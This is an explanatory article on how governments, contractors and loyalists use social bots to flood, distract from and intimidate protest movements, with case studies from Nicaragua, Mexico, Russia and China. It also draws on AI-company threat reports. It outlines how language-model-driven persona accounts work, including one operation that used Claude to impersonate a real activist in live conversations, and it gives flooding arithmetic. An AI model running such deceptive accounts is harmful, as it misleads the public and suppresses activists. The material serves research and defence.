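# Social bots used by governments and other powerful actors against protest movements and social causes

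## What social bots are and why rulers use them against protest

Social bots are social media accounts run by software. Governments, ruling parties, police forces, companies and their contractors have used them against protest movements and social causes to bury the posts that protesters rely on, change the subject, make a government look popular, and smear or frighten activists. *Bots, elections, and social media* (Ferrara, 2019) traces the earliest reports of bots in politics to the United States in 2010, when operators used bots to feign support for some election candidates and smear their opponents.

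People often use the word "bot" too broadly, for any hostile anonymous account, and some campaigns remembered as bot attacks were largely carried out by people posting manually.

### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

*Why Botter*, a study of Russian Twitter by Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022), defines bots as algorithm-controlled accounts that can post, repost, like and reply automatically. Ferrara's definition is slightly looser, covering accounts that software "predominantly" controls. Both are consistent with defining a social bot as an account whose posts, reposts or likes come from software without continuous human control. One Russian bot, with the old-fashioned name Yermolay, had posted more than 12,000 tweets in the style of news headlines. It had six followers, no profile picture, and a scrap of computer code in place of a biography.

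A bot network is a set of social bots under one operator. A troll is a person who posts from fake or anonymous accounts for pay, on orders or out of loyalty, to provoke, praise or attack. A fake account is any account that hides who runs it, whether a person or a program does the posting. A cyborg account is run partly by software and partly by a person. For example, the software may repost all day while the person answers replies.

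These terms depend on whether software or a person produces the posts and, separately, on whether the account conceals who is behind it. Stukal and colleagues count a script that forwards a website's updates to Twitter as a bot, if a trivial one. By that definition, a newspaper's account that automatically posts every new headline is a bot, but it is not fake, because the newspaper doesn't hide that it runs the account. A civil servant who spends the working day writing under ten invented names is a troll with ten fake accounts and no bots. Software that looks for automation would not detect those accounts, although they may mislead readers as much as bots do.

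An activist who writes a week's posts on Sunday and lets a scheduling tool publish them is harder to classify. This is best treated as ordinary human use, because she chose the words and the timing and the account is in her own name. If she also sets the tool to repost everything that carries her movement's hashtag, she is running a cyborg account, though she still isn't hiding who is behind it.

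Ferrara points out that the definition of a social bot does not depend on motive, and some researchers have built bots for socially useful ends. Opposition groups and activists use them too. Stukal and colleagues report that among the bots active in Russian political Twitter, 27 percent favoured the government, 24 percent seemed friendly to its opponents and 49 percent were neutral. Their method deliberately leaves out doubtful cases, so these shares may not cover the most sophisticated bots. Even so, a high count of bots under a political hashtag does not by itself show which side they support.

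A company facing a boycott, a party facing a strike or a police force facing marches over a death in custody has the same reason as a government to want a protest hashtag to fail, and can buy the same tools.

### Hashtags, trends and search

Much of the research concerns Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Protesters use platforms like it to find news that television does not carry, to coordinate on the street by sharing details such as which bridge the police have closed or where the next crowd is gathering, and to show the public and one another how many of them there are. Each of these uses depends on a few of the platform's features.

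A hashtag is a word or phrase preceded by the symbol #. Anyone can put one in a post, and clicking on it brings up other posts that include it, according to X's *How to use hashtags*. A movement can therefore use a hashtag to share messages without a membership list, but it can't keep its opponents from using the same one. A repost, which Twitter called a retweet, passes someone else's post on to one's own followers. It also works as a vote, because the platform counts reposts when it ranks posts by popularity.

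The trending list shows topics that are popular at the moment rather than every day. X describes the method in its *Trends Recommendations*. The system cuts the text of posts into phrases and discards posts from accounts with little credibility, such as new ones with few followers. It counts the remaining phrases over several lengths of time and turns the counts into a score. It then picks trends for each user by location and interests, though users can also see the unpersonalised list for a place. Clicking on a trend opens X's search results for it. A hashtag has a better chance of trending with 10,000 posts in an hour than with 10,000 spread over a month. Trending can bring a protest movement to the attention of people who follow no activists. The credibility filter should now make large numbers of new accounts nearly useless for pushing a trend on X, but this may not have been true of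 Twitter in 2011.

Search results come in two main orders. "Latest" lists matching posts newest first. "Top" ranks them, by a formula that X publishes in its *Search Recommendations*:

score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

In the engagement score, a like, reply, repost or quote has a weight of 1.0, a click on a photo 0.5 and a long pause over the post 0.1. The health score reflects spam reports, blocks and breaches of the rules. The relevance score reflects, among other things, how well the post matches the search terms and how old it is. The system ranks about 500 candidate posts and returns 50. X gives no ranges for the three scores, so the weights alone do not show how much each one matters. However, X's *Top search results FAQs* also list popularity, which includes reposts and replies, first among the criteria.

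Until September 2016, Twitter showed the newest search results first by default, so anyone who attacked a hashtag was attacking a chronological list. Twitter then began to sort the top few results by relevance, according to MarTech's *How Twitter is making its top search results more relevant than recent*. Techweez (2016) reported that the company announced a relevance order that December.

Flooding a protest hashtag with junk works differently in chronological and ranked feeds. Suppose a hashtag draws 20 useful posts a minute and a reader looks at the newest 20, which cover the last minute of news. If bots add 180 junk posts a minute, her 20 posts cover only six seconds and include, on average, two useful ones. She must scroll through 200 posts to see the same minute of news. In a chronological feed, volume alone is enough to bury useful posts. In ranked results, junk sinks unless somebody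 likes or reposts it, so the attacker also needs accounts that do this. Ranking therefore makes the attack harder, but it also allows fake likes that escape the filters to lift hostile posts above genuine ones.

Ranking has since spread well beyond that handful of results. NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches 'Following' Feed On X* reported that X's AI model, Grok, now orders even posts from accounts a user follows, though users can choose chronological order instead. Instagram also orders search results by what its models predict the user will value, according to Meta's *Instagram Search AI system*.

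### Why flood a platform instead of blocking it

A government that dislikes what people read on a platform can block it, but Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies Chinese censorship, explains why that is often the worse choice. Her book *Censored* distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading forbidden things. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, by throttling websites, deleting posts or rearranging search results. Flooding leaves the information in place and surrounds it with distractions.

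Friction and flooding make information harder to get without banning it, so determined people can still find it. But most people are impatient, Roberts argued in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), so making one thing slightly harder to find and another slightly easier can have a big effect on what they read. Governments still use fear against journalists and activists, but they cannot credibly threaten everyone who can reach the public with a phone.

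Blocking, by contrast, is visible, and people who notice that a government is hiding something may go looking for it. Roberts and her co-author Will Hobbs found that when China blocked Instagram, many people who had never bothered to get round the national firewall did so. They soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political material, according to APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an account of her work from a Stanford research centre. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts adds that heavy repression also keeps rulers from seeing what the population thinks.

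Roberts grants that visible censorship such as blocking often scares people off, and that a government has to weigh this deterrence against the risk of backlash. Her argument is strongest for governments with something to lose from a public outcry. It also extends to democracies, where free-speech law limits governments' use of fear and friction but leaves them largely free to use flooding.

Her reasoning about flooding applies to "armies of people or bots", but bots have advantages in cost, scale and secrecy. Stukal and colleagues note that bots draw no salary or overtime, and that one operator can run a great many. Human trolls need a workplace, whose internet address can give away their employer, as happened with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that employed trolls. Bots can run from rented cloud servers anywhere. By 2019, according to Ferrara, some simple bots required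 no programming skill. But platforms delete the bots they catch, and a person may still argue better than a script, though Ferrara was already warning that text generators such as GPT-2, an early language model, would let bots write posts that look genuine.

### Why the apparent size of a movement matters

A ruler who cannot change what people think may still be able to change what people believe others think. Long before social media, the economist Timur Kuran explained why this could be enough. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution surprised almost everyone, including Ayatollah Khomeini. He argued that people hide their dislike of a government as long as the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification.

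In Kuran's model each person holds a private view x, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and has to side with one camp in public. Let S be the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition. The two choices then have these values:

- siding with the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- siding with the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

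Here f and F stand for the social rewards and punishments that come with each camp, and both rise with the camp's expected size. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as a person's public stance moves away from their private view. A person joins the opposition when the second sum is larger. The hope of living under a better government appears in neither sum, because one person's choice has almost no influence on the outcome. Someone who hates the government but expects to be alone in opposing it therefore stays at home.

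Kuran's worked examples show how much can depend on S. In one society the tipping point is 50 percent. If people expect less than that, open support for the opposition shrinks to nothing; if they expect more, each new supporter draws in others until 80 percent have joined. In a society where the opposition can do more for its supporters, the tipping point is 20 percent, and beyond it everyone eventually joins. Suppose people in the second society expect 25 percent to support the opposition openly, and the government persuades them that the figure is 15. In the model, a movement that would have won then collapses, even though no one's private opinion has changed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, says that citizens who hid their views had lent despised governments an "aura of invincibility".

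The model has limits when applied to bots. Kuran assumed that everybody forms the same estimate of S, and he was explaining revolutions, which are rarer and larger than marches. In another of his examples, there is so little discontent that no change in expectations could start a revolution, and such a government would gain nothing from faking its popularity. Evidence is also needed on whether people judge the size of a movement from hashtags and trending lists at all.

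Stukal and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a potential opposition supporter in Russia, who weighs the drawbacks of joining against the benefits. Four tactics follow from this reasoning.

Flooding in the narrow sense, also called message dilution, buries information by posting so much irrelevant or hostile material under a hashtag or search term that useful posts become hard to find. Automated accounts did this to the hashtags of Moscow's election protesters in 2011. If people cannot find out where a march starts, they never reach the point of weighing the risks of joining it.

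Changing the subject works on people who are not looking for news of the protest. Operators fill the platform with other news, which need not flatter the government, so that fewer people think about the grievance or expect others to act on it. These operators may care about online attention for its own sake, since Stukal and colleagues found that Russian pro-government bots reacted more strongly to bursts of opposition posting than to street protests.

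Governments can use social bots for astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. This can make a government with little support seem to have a majority and make protesters seem like a fringe. It depends on concealment, because readers who recognise the support as fake may conclude that the government could not find real supporters.

Intimidation makes people expect worse consequences from joining a protest. Abuse and talk of reprisals make arrest or violence seem more likely, and smears against a movement's leaders make it less respectable to be seen with them. Stukal and colleagues suggest that people may be better at rebutting activists' arguments, while bots may be better at frightening activists, because software can send threats or publish stolen emails in bulk.

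## Who orders, supplies and runs the accounts

A post that helps to bury a protest hashtag usually has several people behind it. A client orders it or pays for it, someone supplies the accounts, someone writes the text or has a language model write it, and software or staff publish it. One government office may do all of this, or the work may pass through companies whose employees never learn who the client is. Investigators tend to learn a fair amount about the accounts but little or nothing about the client.

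### From client to post

The clients are best documented in China. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, draws on procurement records, company websites and leaked files to describe a large market in "public sentiment" services. A central directive of 2016 made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to outbreaks of online criticism, which can damage officials' careers. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now buy software to monitor what people write about them, as do police and propaganda departments. Vendors often also sell systems for organising comments that distract from criticism or steer it. Even fifth-tier cities with little exposure abroad increasingly want their suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts. So a local office could flood a Chinese protest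 hashtag with junk without orders from Beijing.

Hiring a company also lets the client deny involvement. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on misuse of its AI model Claude, describes about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on their stories. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency, whose political line changed with whoever was paying. Of at least 8,913 articles, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and these typically supported its government, including over its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic thought the activity might serve a customer with a stake in that conflict, but could not identify one and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

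Some operators register new accounts, as the French agency did for most of its commenters in June and July 2025. Others buy them in bulk, as the people who attacked Moscow's protest hashtags in 2011 appear to have done. Because platforms distrust new accounts, some operators build up a stock in advance. Anthropic found a commercial surveillance vendor that seemed to be holding more than 255 invented accounts for later use, and an Istanbul company that made its accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before putting them to use.

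Others steal accounts. By May 2026 a Russian campaign had taken over hundreds of accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, and used them to post against Ukraine. Many belonged to journalists, academics and filmmakers. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, researchers have linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, and to a Kremlin influence network known as Matryoshka. Joseph Bodnar of the institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, warned against overrating the campaign's reach, saying that sophistication is not the same as impact.

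A stolen account comes with its owner's followers, which may matter more than the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who worked for Rybar, a pro-Russian media brand, and asked for seven tweets in one prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. The sample is small, but all six tweets came from the same prompt, so the quality of the writing probably explains little of the difference.

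The role of software in posting also varies. On the Chinese platforms Ohlberg describes, human trolls run the accounts and software helps manage their work. An administrator uses the platform to assign tasks, hand out talking points, set when and where each comment is posted and track who has done the work. The makers call these platforms "smart", but one product's three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

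### State employees

In April 2018 students led protests across Nicaragua, which Daniel Ortega's government repressed. That month staff at TELCOR, the state telecommunications and postal institute, began creating fake accounts. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed the network in October 2021 and described it in detail in its *October 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021). "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is the platforms' term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who they are or who controls them, and platforms call the removal of such a group a takedown.

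The detailed report lists 937 Facebook accounts, 140 pages, 24 groups and 363 Instagram accounts. Meta's shorter announcement gives slightly lower totals of 896 Facebook accounts, 132 pages and 362 Instagram accounts. Most operators worked at the postal service's headquarters in Managua, and smaller groups worked from the Supreme Court and the social security institute. They posted from nine to five on weekdays, with an hour for lunch, and only a few worked at weekends. Meta called this a troll farm, and its evidence shows people working shifts.

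Some of the accounts posed as students at the National Autonomous University in Managua, a centre of the protests. Others posed as ordinary supporters of the government, called on "the people" to act against the demonstrators and defended the jailing of opposition figures. The staff also reported critics to Facebook to try to get them removed. Meta rejected the great majority of these reports, including an attempt to take down photographs that apparently showed the troll office. From late 2019 the staff shifted towards praising the government through invented media brands.

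*Multi-platform troll farm linked to Nicaraguan government* (2021), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, counted about 757,000 accounts that followed at least one part of the network. It also found branches on Twitter, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok. The follower count does not show how many people read the posts or how many followers were fake.

The evidence of who ran or ordered the Nicaraguan operation was unusually strong. Meta could see where the activity came from and found technical overlaps with official government and party pages. Outsiders could check one link themselves, because the network's Redvolución site used the same web analytics code as Radio Nicaragua's site. In 2021, Meta also removed networks that it linked to the governments of Ethiopia, Uganda, Sudan, Thailand and Azerbaijan.

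China's police appear to run a much larger operation. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in the user's province and equivalent teams elsewhere. Together the teams used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms.

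One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the operators themselves, who had reason to exaggerate their effort to their superiors but little reason to invent such a poor result.

OpenAI could match some of the claims to real activity. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and such material had spread in August 2023. The user also described dozens of accounts that impersonated the dissident Hui Bo, so that people searching for him would find a fake account instead. OpenAI found many such accounts on X, and five more on Bluesky that had all appeared on 5 December 2024. OpenAI could not verify many other claims, including those about offline pressure on families.

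### Contractors

Alberto Escorcia, a Mexican blogger who researches protest networks, watched a commercial trade in trolls develop. During the 2012 student movement, he saw spambots fill the hashtags protesters used for organising with thousands of automated tweets. After Twitter learned to spot hundreds of identical messages arriving in a split second, the operators put people behind the accounts. In openDemocracy's *Mexico's misinformation wars*, Escorcia says these people have no real politics of their own. He had seen them promote the government's energy reform, campaign against a sugar tax and spread death threats.

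In 2014 a troll operator came to Escorcia out of guilt and said she had received 50,000 pesos an hour, almost $2,500 by openDemocracy's conversion, to run up to 150 accounts against #YaMeCanse ("I've had enough"). Protesters were using the hashtag after the disappearance of 43 students from Ayotzinapa. Her confession is rare first-hand evidence that somebody paid for the attack, but it doesn't establish who. Escorcia is also the only public source for it, and the rate is so high that it may have been for a whole team rather than one person.

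In 2018 Carlos Merlo, who called himself Mexico's "king of fake news", demonstrated his method to BuzzFeed's reporters by turning his company's slogan into a hashtag. In two hours it became the fourth most popular trend in Mexico. He had written the tweets beforehand in an Excel file, and a program posted them through his accounts. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2018) counted more than 4,000 tweets from 213 accounts, or about 20 each, where two would be normal. Several accounts posted the same sentences, but other posts varied so much that DFRLab thought some employees were also typing by hand, which would make this a mixture of bots and trolls.

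DFRLab then followed the same accounts into that year's election campaign. The accounts promoted a candidate for governor from MORENA, the party of the presidential front-runner, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. They also attacked López Obrador over the price of his shoes, and attacked his conservative rival, Ricardo Anaya. At least one account boosted a Senate candidate from the ruling party, though DFRLab considered this too little to prove a paid campaign. DFRLab inferred from the pattern that local political groups were buying the service, but no contract or payment came to light.

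Merlo's demonstration is the stronger evidence, because it used only a couple of hundred accounts to put a phrase with no public following among the country's top trends. The phrase was an advertising slogan, but the same kind of program can as easily promote a smear against a strike.

By 2026 the Istanbul company's product had grown into a platform that, according to Anthropic, it sold for use in Malaysian politics. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts and a control panel for setting how many artificial views each target should receive. Someone requested a million views for the sitting prime minister's account, but this doesn't show that his office made the request. The company also combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 constituencies, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. It sought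 a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

### Loyalists

Some pro-government bots may belong to people whom nobody hired. Stukal and colleagues, whose study of Russian Twitter was discussed earlier, argue that politicians and businessmen can use bots to win favour. The public cannot easily trace a bot to its owner, so a businessman runs little risk of embarrassment at home or abroad. He can, however, tell officials privately that the bots are his, and may get easier access to public money in return. The best time to do this is when the opposition is active and loyalty is most welcome.

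Officials have a related motive for using bots. The Kremlin has pressed regional governors to pay more attention to social media, but their staff often lack the skills to attract an audience. They use bots to inflate the numbers instead, which deceives the governors' superiors at least as much as the public. Stukal and colleagues cite a count in which bots made up between 13 and 63 percent of the followers of governors' Instagram accounts.

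If the argument is right, a wave of bots against a protest is poor evidence of an order from the top. But the argument has only anecdotal support. Stukal and colleagues did not identify who ran the bots they studied, or name any businessman whose bots earned him a contract.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an account belongs to a loyalist or a paid marketer. In a Kenyan operation that Anthropic disrupted, one user had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to sound like spontaneous comment. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user ran the same routine for retail brands, which suggests a marketer with paying clients. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and could not say which organisation, if any, was behind the operation.

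### Foreign state services

Security services also run accounts aimed at other countries. In July 2024 the US government announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), staff at RT, Russia's state-run news network, developed the system, and the Federal Security Service (FSB) operated it. The software used AI to create profiles of invented people, many of them supposedly Americans, which the operators used to promote messages that suited the Russian government. X suspended the remaining accounts.

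The evidence comes from affidavits, sworn statements that investigators give a judge to obtain a warrant, rather than from a trial verdict. But Canadian and Dutch agencies co-signed a technical advisory on the system. The department said the aim was to spread disinformation and sow discord in the United States and elsewhere, but did not name any protest movement as a target in its announcement. The case therefore documents a foreign service running bots on a large scale, but not an attack on a particular cause.

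### How a model-run account differs from a script

A script carries out choices that somebody made in advance. Merlo's program took a line from a spreadsheet, posted it from one of his accounts and went on to the next. A program like that does not read replies, so a protester who asks one of its accounts a question gets no answer, or gets another line from the spreadsheet. An operator can combine ten openings, ten middles and ten endings into 1,000 different sentences, but they all share a structure that readers and researchers can learn to recognise.

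A large language model generates new text in response to a written prompt, so the software around it can work in a loop:

1. Persona: The operator writes a description of an invented person, with a name, a job, opinions and a way of talking. The software puts it at the start of every request to the model, which keeps the character fairly steady from one post to the next.
2. Reading: The software collects other people's posts, including replies to the account, and adds them to the request along with the operator's aims.
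3. Choice: The model's output states what the account should do about each post. It may recommend a like, a share, a comment or nothing at all.
4. Wording: If the choice is to comment, the model writes a fresh text that fits that conversation. Ten accounts can make the same point without having a sentence in common.
5. Memory: A model does not carry anything over from one request to the next on its own. The software therefore saves notes on what the account has said and to whom, and adds the relevant ones to later requests.

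The software then publishes the result and starts again. Much of this loop was already in use in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, including deciding whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The accounts' messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any state.

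An account in this loop is still a social bot, unlike one whose owner copies text from a chatbot and pastes it into X. The Kenyan user seems to have copied and pasted, since some batches came with a button for copying all 50 tweets. China's police teams are also closer to trolls than to bots, since they have hundreds of people at keyboards and use AI models to help with translation and profiling.

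Anthropic's most detailed example of an AI system given a persona and memory is an operation its investigators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement hostile to the Iranian government. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Memory files stored banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, so the system could keep producing material without a person directing each session. The operators also used it to send a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

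In the closest government-aligned case in the same report, a person remained involved in the conversations. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, while Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The operator also planned mass reporting and bot amplification against Uyghur journalists abroad. Claude refused to create fake personas on a large scale, and Anthropic did not report that the bot campaign took place.

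### Model-run accounts that governments have used

Investigators have caught governments using AI models for office work more often than for running accounts. In 2026 Anthropic linked one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator gave Claude a standing persona called "Deadshot" and a file of instructions for dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood. Claude produced briefings, dossiers on critics and speeches for the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. On 4 June 2026, accounts in the network posted nearly identical graphics under #SudanIslamists, but a simple script could have done the posting.

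China-based users asked ChatGPT for somewhat more technical help, including code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which also describes invented American and Chinese immigrant personas alongside these requests. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind fake journalists and a think tank. The Iranian operation also posted comments in bulk.

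Each company sees only how people use its own models, so neither can observe operators who run downloadable models on private machines. The Chinese police reports mentioned trials of such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The most direct evidence of autonomous bots therefore came from journalists. In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation which found that groups in China, Iran and Israel, some state-backed and some private, had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots. Only five months earlier, Ohlberg had written that fully autonomous systems in China still seemed to be largely in testing.

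Most of the material from these operations drew little or no genuine response. Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to one community on one platform, to six. The Kenyan operation scored one, the Malaysian platform two and the Emirati network three. Anthropic stopped several operations early, though, so their low scores are weak evidence of how far they might have spread.

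### The GoLaxy documents

A leak of 399 pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known evidence that a Chinese company wanted to build such accounts. Brett Goldstein, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the files in April 2025 and studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist there who reads Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* gives their account. The documents describe personas that would be tailored to individual targets using data from social platforms. They also contain profiles of 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

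GoLaxy's work on Hong Kong and Taiwan is the part relevant to protest. According to *Incident 1169* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, the files indicate that GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) says that the company "apparently" deployed AI-driven campaigns in both places to shape opinion and suppress dissent. The Record goes further and describes the personas as already operational.

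This evidence is open to doubt. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that an employee unhappy about pay and conditions seems to have leaked the files, and that most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work therefore predates ChatGPT, and tracking accounts is different from running personas. GoLaxy denied building any bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong, but it removed references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it. According to Ohlberg's summary of the research, the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to take part in sophisticated campaigns.

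GoLaxy's relationship with the state is also less clear than headlines suggest. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) reports that the firm claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. The US defence news site Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. A company looking for contracts has reason to exaggerate its connections and technology, so its internal sales material is weak evidence of either.

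### Cost and scale

Few sources give prices, and those that do measure different things. The figures below come from investigators, platforms and the operators themselves.

| Operation | Who ran it | Accounts | Money or staff on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 2018–2021 | State employees | 937 on Facebook, 363 on Instagram | About $12,000 for advertising; wages unknown | Meta |
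| Chinese police teams, reports from 2025 | State employees | Thousands | 300 operators in one province | OpenAI |
| Attack on #YaMeCanse, 2014 | A paid operator | Up to 150 | 50,000 pesos an hour | openDemocracy |
| Merlo's demonstration, 2018 | Contractor | 213 on Twitter | Unknown | DFRLab |
| Malaysian platform, 2026 | Contractor | About 1,000 on X | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | RT and the FSB | 968 on X | Unknown | U.S. Department of Justice |
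| Emirati network, 2026 | An operator linked to officials | About 300 | Unknown | Anthropic |

Several of these networks, with very different owners, had around 1,000 accounts each. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X removed a Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts in August 2026, though only about 200 of them had posted in the campaign against AI data centres that made the news. X's head of product has alleged that China controls between 5 and 10 million accounts on the platform, a figure Ohlberg reports without vouching for it.

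The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for political interference in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year, the largest budget on record. Besides social media, the proposals included local agents and large in-person events, and one set of options for Madagascar raised the idea of inflaming protests. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the proposals.

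Benson argues that language models have removed the old limits of cost, scale and human labour on propaganda. The cases from 2025 and 2026 support him on writing, especially in foreign languages, but not on creating and running fake accounts. Ohlberg found in GoLaxy's own files that the company was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook. To evade the platforms' detection, it had moved from bulk automation to imitating individual users, which takes more effort per account.

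## Flooding protest hashtags and search results

Flooding is easy partly because X does not require a hashtag to be relevant to the post it appears in, according to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of manipulation tactics. Another review, *A Framework for Information Disorder* (2025), describes flooding as a common tactic of authoritarian regimes and of political actors across the spectrum, used in part to exhaust the public's attention.

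### The arithmetic of a flood

Suppose people post h useful messages a minute under a hashtag, and bots post b junk messages. For someone reading in chronological order:

- useful share of posts = h / (h + b)
- posts to scroll through for each useful one = (h + b) / h

In the earlier example of 20 useful posts and 180 junk posts a minute, one post in ten is useful. A reader who spends two seconds on each post can read 30 a minute, which was enough to read everything before the flood. Now about three of the 30 posts she reads each minute are useful, and she misses the other 17 useful ones.

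The larger a movement is, the more junk posts an attacker needs to flood its hashtag. Holding genuine posts to 10 percent of the total takes nine junk posts for every genuine one. That means 180 a minute against a hashtag for a single march that gets 20 genuine posts a minute, but 18,000 a minute against a national movement that gets 2,000. Small hashtags are therefore the easiest to flood, and they may carry the most practical information, such as where the police are.

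Ranking search results can reduce the effect of flooding. If there are h genuine posts and b junk posts, and the ranking formula makes a junk post only w times as likely as a genuine one to appear, the useful share of the results is h / (h + wb). Ranking makes no difference when w is 1 and removes all the junk when w is 0. If one post in ten is genuine, a w of 0.1 raises the useful share from 10 percent to 53 percent. To bring it back down to 10 percent, the attacker must either post ten times as much junk or raise w with fake likes and reposts.

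These formulas count every genuine post as useful, although many are slogans or repeats. They also assume that readers depend on the hashtag. Someone who already follows a few reliable organisers can ignore the hashtag and lose little, so flooding probably harms newcomers most.

### Moscow, 5–6 December 2011

Thousands of people protested after Russia's parliamentary elections of December 2011, amid widespread reports of ballot stuffing. Police arrested hundreds of them in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square, including the anti-corruption blogger Alexei Navalny. The hashtag #триумфальная (Triumfalnaya) quickly became one of the most used on Twitter. Thousands of accounts then began filling it with abuse of the protesters, praise for the Kremlin and meaningless text, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported in an article that Sampsonia Way republished as *Twitter Bots Drown Out Anti-Kremlin Tweets*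 (2011).

Maxim Goncharov of the security company Trend Micro saw batches of five to seven identical tweets from accounts that had been silent for months. He told ABC News that at the height of the attack, ten messages a second arrived under the hashtag (Ferran, 2011, *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution*).

The fullest account is *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012) by Thomas, Grier and Paxson, three computer scientists who had access to Twitter's own records of registrations, logins and searches. They started with every account that had used #триумфальная on 5 or 6 December, then added the other hashtags those accounts used that had at least 1,500 participants. This gave them 20 hashtags, including the Russian words for "election" and "rally", and 46,846 accounts.

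The researchers classed 25,860 of the accounts as bots. Twitter's spam detection system had already suspended 24,203 of these. The researchers identified the other 1,657 by their names and email addresses, which followed the same automatically generated patterns. They checked 150 of those by hand and found that only 2 percent had been wrongly classed as bots.

The bots sent 440,793 tweets over the two days, in two waves. The first was a short burst at about 8 p.m. on 5 December. The second began at about 3 p.m. the next day and lasted longer, mixing incomprehensible tweets with partisan jeers. At the peak, the bots posted 1,846 tweets a minute.

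Genuine users posted 876,774 tweets over the same two days, more than the bots did. Each bot sent about 17 tweets on average and each genuine account about 42, so a limit on posts per account would have caught more protesters than bots. The flood worked because the bots concentrated their posts in a short period. Genuine accounts averaged about 304 tweets a minute. If they were posting at that rate during the peak, only about 14 percent of the posts a chronological reader saw were genuine. This is a rough estimate, because genuine users were probably busier than average at that hour, while some of their tweets may not have carried the attacked hashtags.

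#### Where the accounts came from

Registration records suggest that somebody created the accounts in bulk, although Goncharov had described them as hacked. Of the suspended accounts, 99.5 percent had separate addresses at mail.ru, a Russian email provider, and their names followed four patterns that did not occur among legitimate mail.ru users. Thomas and colleagues searched a year of mail.ru registrations for the same patterns and found 975,283 Twitter accounts. Twitter had suspended only a fifth of them, and 80 percent had no friends, followers or tweets. The total is an estimate, since about 4 percent of a hand-checked sample were legitimate.

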